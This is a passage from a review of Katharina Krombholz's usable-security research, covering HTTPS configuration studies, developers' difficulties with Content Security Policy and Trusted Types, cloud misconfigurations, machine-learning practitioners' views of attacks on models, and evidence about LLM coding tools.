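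Nobody in Bonn failed to create the keys or the signing request. Participants who failed to set up HTTPS by hand had trouble placing files, setting permissions or editing Apache's configuration. One participant could not get Apache to show an ordinary web page but still set up HTTPS with Certbot. Tiefenau and colleagues were surprised that nobody failed at the keys or the request, and this does seem at odds with the 19 students who had to repeat their requests in 2017. The difference is probably because the CA's website in Bonn supplied the commands. One participant said the work "basically was just copy pasting". The cryptographic steps may therefore be easy to carry out with good instructions, even if they are hard to understand.

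Certbot left some problems unsolved. Many sites have two addresses, with and without "www", and a certificate for only one triggers a warning at the other. Certbot displayed no message about this. Three of the 16 participants who succeeded both ways ended up with a certificate that did not match their server's name, so only 13 appear in the table with a good grade. The researchers recommend that Certbot offer to cover both addresses. Certbot also did not enable HSTS by default, and only three of the 16 added it.

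Participants found Certbot easier in nearly every respect but less transparent. One called it a "black box", and another found the lack of transparency slightly worrying in a security tool. Nobody used the program's option to show more detail. The discomfort is reasonable, because an administrator who doesn't know what a program has changed will find it harder to repair the setup. But the study ended once the site was running, so it could not show whether this happens in practice.

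### Experienced administrators in 2022

Both laboratory studies relied on students, and Tiefenau and colleagues warn against applying their success rates to administrators in general. Mai, Schedler and colleagues surveyed 96 experienced administrators about the earlier findings for *Are HTTPS Configurations Still a Challenge?* (2022). Krombholz was the last of the four authors.

The answers confirmed that Let's Encrypt and programs like Certbot made it simpler to configure HTTPS and keep it running. They also showed that trust and usability problems kept some administrators from adopting Certbot, so the unease about a black box was not limited to students who had used the tool for an afternoon. A survey is a good way to learn why administrators avoid a program, but it is weaker evidence that the program makes servers more secure. Administrators can be wrong about their own settings, and many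 participants in 2017 had mistakenly thought they were finished.

Mai and colleagues cite scans in which more than half of the most popular websites were still poorly configured. The 2019 paper on mental models had put the share with inadequate security at 36.3 percent in October 2018. The standard rises as researchers discover new attacks, so a server can lose its good grade even if nobody changes it. The higher share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that administrators got worse.

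In *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2022*, Helme (2022) found that about 75 percent of the top million sites used HTTPS, and that growth in both HTTPS and HSTS had nearly levelled off. Helme wonders whether anyone maintains the remaining sites. If nobody does, an easier tool will not help, because nobody will run it.

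## Developers, machine-learning practitioners and the question of LLM tools

Much of what confused administrators came from software that other people had written. Krombholz, a guest on CISPA's podcast in August 2022, aims in her research to solve security problems during development rather than pass them on to users, according to CISPA's *Usable Security with Dr. Katharina Krombholz* (2022).

In CISPA's *Research Group Krombholz*, she similarly writes that her group focuses on "disruptive technology" and designs security technology that is easier to use, as well as studying users. Besides HTTPS and Bitcoin, she mentions the cryptocurrency Ethereum, secure messaging and everyday devices connected to the internet.

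Solving problems during development puts a lot of responsibility on developers, who may not find security any easier than administrators do.

### Why developers struggled with CSP

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets a script into a page on a website the victim trusts. The attacker might, for example, hide it in a comment that the site shows to other visitors. The browser can't distinguish this script from the site's own code, so it runs both with the same powers. The script can then take over the victim's login session or order a bank transfer.

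Content Security Policy (CSP) limits the damage. The website sends the browser rules about which scripts may run, for example only those from the site itself and one advertising company. The policy also blocks inline scripts, which are written directly into the page, because an attacker's code often arrives that way.

Many sites have inline scripts of their own. A developer can allow them with a setting called "unsafe-inline", but this also allows the attacker's scripts. A safer option is a nonce, a random number that the server puts in both the policy and the tags of the site's own scripts. The browser runs only scripts with the right number, which an attacker can't guess.

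Scans had shown that most sites' Content Security Policies (CSPs) were easy to bypass but, as with HTTPS, revealed little about why. For *12 Angry Developers*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2021) therefore worked with 12 web developers who had experience with CSP. Krombholz was the fourth of five authors.

Finding even 12 participants was difficult. The team e-mailed popular websites that used CSP and phoned web development companies, but nobody signed up. A LinkedIn advertisement brought 11 responses, ten of which seemed to come from bots. Most participants came through OWASP, a foundation for web security, so they probably cared more about security than the average developer. Still, half of them had no security training and were self-taught.

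Each participant gave a 45-minute interview and then spent 45 minutes on a coding task. Where they could, the researchers looked up past and present policies on the participants' own sites. They asked participants how they had made a policy secure, why it was weak or why they had given up. Participants also drew an XSS attack and explained where CSP would stop it. In the coding task, they wrote a policy for a small note-taking app that the team had deliberately filled with common difficulties. They shared their screens, thought aloud and could look up anything. The researchers did not grade the policies, so the study shows where developers got stuck but gives no failure rate.

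| Obstacle | Participants, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Lack of time or money | 10 |
| Browsers support CSP features differently | 8 |
| Inline scripts | 8 |
| Inline event handlers | 8 |
| Browsers' error messages differ | 7 |
| Poor support in web frameworks | 6 |
| Old code | 5 |
| Code from other companies | 4 |

Event handlers came up mainly in the coding task. An event handler is code attached to part of a page, such as a button, that runs when someone clicks on it. A developer who has allowed inline scripts with a nonce might try the same for a button, but nonces only work on script tags. The developer can instead list a hash, or fingerprint, of each permitted piece of code. In some browsers this also requires a setting called "unsafe-hashes", which put off four participants who had considered it. One participant concluded that "unsafe-inline" was the only way to make the buttons work.

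Ten participants permitted scripts from other companies by allowing each company's whole domain. An attacker who finds a suitable script anywhere on that domain may be able to bypass the policy. Nobody used nonces for these scripts, although Roth and colleagues consider this the easiest and safest method. They put much of the blame on online guides, which presented nonces as a fix only for inline scripts and gave sample policies that allowed entire domains. Automatic policy generators had the same weakness. The students in the 2017 HTTPS experiment had also depended on whatever tutorial they found.

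Some participants misunderstood CSP itself. Two thought of XSS as a server-side problem and concluded that the server enforces the policy, although the browser does. Another believed that CSP also stops cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious site makes a visitor's browser send commands to a site where the visitor is logged in. A developer who believes this might not add a separate defence against it.

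But better knowledge would not have solved everything. Half of the participants said security was often a secondary goal in development. If a company adds CSP to a finished application, using "unsafe-inline" takes much less work than rewriting old code. Two participants who had made CSP part of development from the start had far fewer of these problems. Their experience fits the aim Krombholz gave in the podcast, though two people are not much evidence.

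Roth and colleagues want browser makers to agree on how CSP should work and what its error messages should look like. They also suggest that frameworks create the nonces and that programming tools warn about inline code as developers write it. However, strong defaults may not be enough, since a developer may switch off a default that breaks the page. The paper cites an experiment by Gorski and others in which 30 students used a web framework that enforced CSP by default, and this did not lead to better security.

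### Trusted Types, misconfigurations and the cloud

Trusted Types, a newer browser feature against XSS, stops a page from passing text to a function that could run it as code unless a program called a sanitizer has first made the text safe. In theory, the developer only needs to write a good sanitizer. For *Trust Me If You Can*, Roth, Gröber and colleagues (2024), again with Krombholz as a co-author, interviewed 13 web developers and gave them a coding task. They found important weaknesses in the feature's design and documentation, and urged the standards body to address them before standardizing it.

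Krombholz had also worked on the causes of misconfiguration in general. CISPA lists a 2018 paper by Constanze Dietrich, Krombholz, Kevin Borgolte and Tobias Fiebig on how system operators see security misconfigurations. A 2019 poster with Aftab Alam and Sven Bugiel covered developers' problems with WebAuthn, a standard for logging in without a password.

The most recent of these studies is about cloud services, where developers often do work that administrators once did. For *Mapping the Cloud*, Hashmi, Kashif and colleagues (2026) collected 251,904 posts about cloud security and privacy from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They read and categorised 625 of the posts, and most of the detailed findings come from these. Problems with authentication and access control appeared in all seven kinds of cloud work they identified, from building apps to managing databases.

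In one case, someone had followed Amazon's example policy for access to stored files but still couldn't open them. The policy was correct but attached to the wrong role, the identity under which a program runs. Hashmi and colleagues suggest templates for different roles and tools that detect when a permission is in the wrong place.

### How practitioners pictured attacks on machine learning

A developer who adds machine learning to a product also has to think about attacks on the model. In poisoning, an attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns something wrong. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular pattern. In evasion, the attacker changes the input rather than the model, for example by slightly altering an image so that the model misclassifies it. An attacker may also query a model to work out whether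 a particular person's record was in its training data (membership inference), or to collect enough outputs to build a copy (model stealing).

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) examined how people who build machine-learning products understand attacks on these systems. Krombholz was the last of the five authors, and the team presented the study at SOUPS in 2022. They interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinationals had declined after internal risk assessments. Participants drew how their system worked, from the data to the finished model, and added possible attacks and defences.

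The machine-learning practitioners in the study often confused attacks on models with ordinary security problems. Anyone who can send queries to a model may be able to attempt membership inference, but one participant said an attacker would have to break in and log in to the company's computer. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python library. The researchers acknowledge that their questionnaire caused this misunderstanding, since the word is used for attacks on both software and models.

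The confusion may also matter less than it seems. A third participant began talking about evasion and moved on to the keys needed to reach the system. Protecting those keys does make evasion harder if only people with a key can send the model input. Bieringer and colleagues leave open whether companies should treat the two kinds of security separately. The participants did distinguish between them. They took ordinary threats for granted, but seven of the 15 doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack their models, and four saw such attacks as someone else's responsibility.

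Thirteen participants mentioned ordinary defences such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned measures that make attacks on models harder, but they often used them for other reasons. Several, for example, had people checking the model's data or results without thinking of this as a defence against poisoning. A company that doesn't know such a measure protects its model might drop it to save money.

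Five participants did not mention attacks on models until the interviewers asked, and six said they felt unsure about the subject. Their training did not seem to make much difference. One participant who claimed no knowledge of security correctly described how someone could copy a model by sending it 100,000 images and collecting the results. With 15 participants, though, the study could not reliably test the effect of training.

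Most academic work on these attacks is about a single model, but the researchers also noticed that practitioners usually described several models in a row or a model inside a larger product. This probably explains some of the mixing, since an attacker can target any part of the product.

### How many had met an attack

A larger survey of 139 practitioners followed in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Of these practitioners, 17.3 percent said their AI systems had been circumvented. Krombholz was again the last of five authors.

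Of the 24 people who make up the 17.3 percent, only five, or 3.6 percent of the sample, described an attack on a model or its training data. Two of these were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants themselves doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. Of the other 19 people, six described data breaches, four described other ordinary attacks, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to tell whether the attack targeted machine learning.

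That leaves three people, about 2 percent. One reported that job seekers flooded a recruitment system to improve their chances. Another wrote vaguely about systems retrained to give false results. In the clearest case, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them, so they delayed the work or sabotaged the labels. None of this required much knowledge of machine learning. One of the 15 people interviewed earlier had similarly seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for fraud, probably without knowing the research term for it.

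The true share could be higher. Thirty-five of the participants were academics without industry experience, who had less opportunity to see an attack on a working product, and some attacks may have gone unnoticed. But the researchers recruited partly through online groups for people interested in machine learning, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Members of these groups may be more likely to recognise or suspect an attack.

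Grosse and colleagues also asked why participants considered each attack relevant or irrelevant to their work. The numbers in brackets are how often each reason came up.

| Attack | Most common reason for concern | Most common reason to dismiss it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Matters in their application (10) | Outsiders can't reach the data (14) |
| Evasion | Makes the model perform worse (11) | Outsiders can't reach the data (11) |
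| Membership inference | Exposes private data (21) | Doesn't apply to their use (10) |
| Model stealing | Loss of intellectual property (8) | Doesn't apply to their use (13) |

Many of the dismissals seem sensible. A hospital supplier that trains a model on its own clinical studies has less to fear from poisoning than a company that collects data from the public. But five participants dismissed evasion by citing their training data, which an attacker doesn't need to touch. Six others thought evasion mattered but did not see it as a security issue. One suggested it might just be overfitting, an ordinary error in which a model learns its training examples too closely.

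The survey included an invented attack, in which training data would delete the finished model, to check whether participants were worried about everything. Some rated it as highly relevant, but overall participants took it less seriously than the real attacks.

Before naming any attacks, Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about security challenges and counted 35 mentions of ordinary security and 21 of attacks on machine learning. They take this as a sign that practitioners worry more about ordinary threats. They are probably right, but the counts are weak evidence of confusion, because access control is a good answer to a general question about the security of AI systems.

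The 40 participants who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them and had more protective measures in place. Education might therefore help, but Grosse and colleagues point out that people who are already worried may be the ones who learn about such attacks.

### Developers and LLM tools

Both machine-learning studies appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They are about people who build models and provide little evidence about developers who use a large language model (LLM) to write or check code.

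No title in CISPA's *Publications by Katharina Krombholz* is about developers' use of LLM tools, although a few entries for 2025 and 2026 give only the conference name. Krombholz's description of her group's agenda does not mention AI either, so there is no good basis for crediting her with findings about coding assistants.

Most of her recent titles are about ordinary users. Besides the smart glasses paper, another from 2026 is about the privacy and consent of bystanders. In 2025 she co-authored an evaluation of the warnings meant to protect people from stalkers who use AirTags, Apple's tracking devices. Other papers from that year are about how blind and low-vision people manage passwords, and about the permission an iPhone app needs to contact other devices on a home network. A 2023 paper with Maryam Mustafa and others looked at how gender disparities, religion and family values affect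 privacy for teenagers in Pakistan.

*Mapping the Cloud* comes closest to addressing LLM tools. Hashmi and colleagues analysed the posts from after September 2022 separately, because ChatGPT came out soon afterwards. They found no new broad themes in a sample of 100 later posts and concluded that the main difficulties had stayed the same "even in the LLM era".

This doesn't show that LLMs failed to help, because someone who got a good answer from a chatbot had no reason to post the question on Stack Overflow. The sample therefore leaves out the people whom LLMs helped most. Hashmi and colleagues note that there were fewer posts in 2023 and 2024, and connect this with the move to chatbots. Their data also ends in March 2024, and LLMs have become much better at programming since then. A study they cite, in which people still preferred human answers on Stack Overflow to those from an LLM, also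 predates these improvements.

The team itself used an LLM, GPT-4, to generate 450 keywords for finding posts about security and privacy. The researchers checked samples of the results by hand and removed 17 keywords that mostly found irrelevant posts. "Updates", for instance, usually referred to database changes, not security updates.

As a co-author, Krombholz shares the paper's view that LLMs are a promising way to help people configure cloud services. In the blog post *Mapping Community Responses to Cloud Security Misconfigurations*, her co-author Hashmi calls for research on LLMs that take the operator's own setup into account. Hashmi also wants researchers to prepare accurate training data, since a model could otherwise learn from people's mistakes. The study did not test Hashmi's proposals.

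The example of the files on Amazon's service shows why the setup matters, because an LLM given only the policy would have had nothing to fix.
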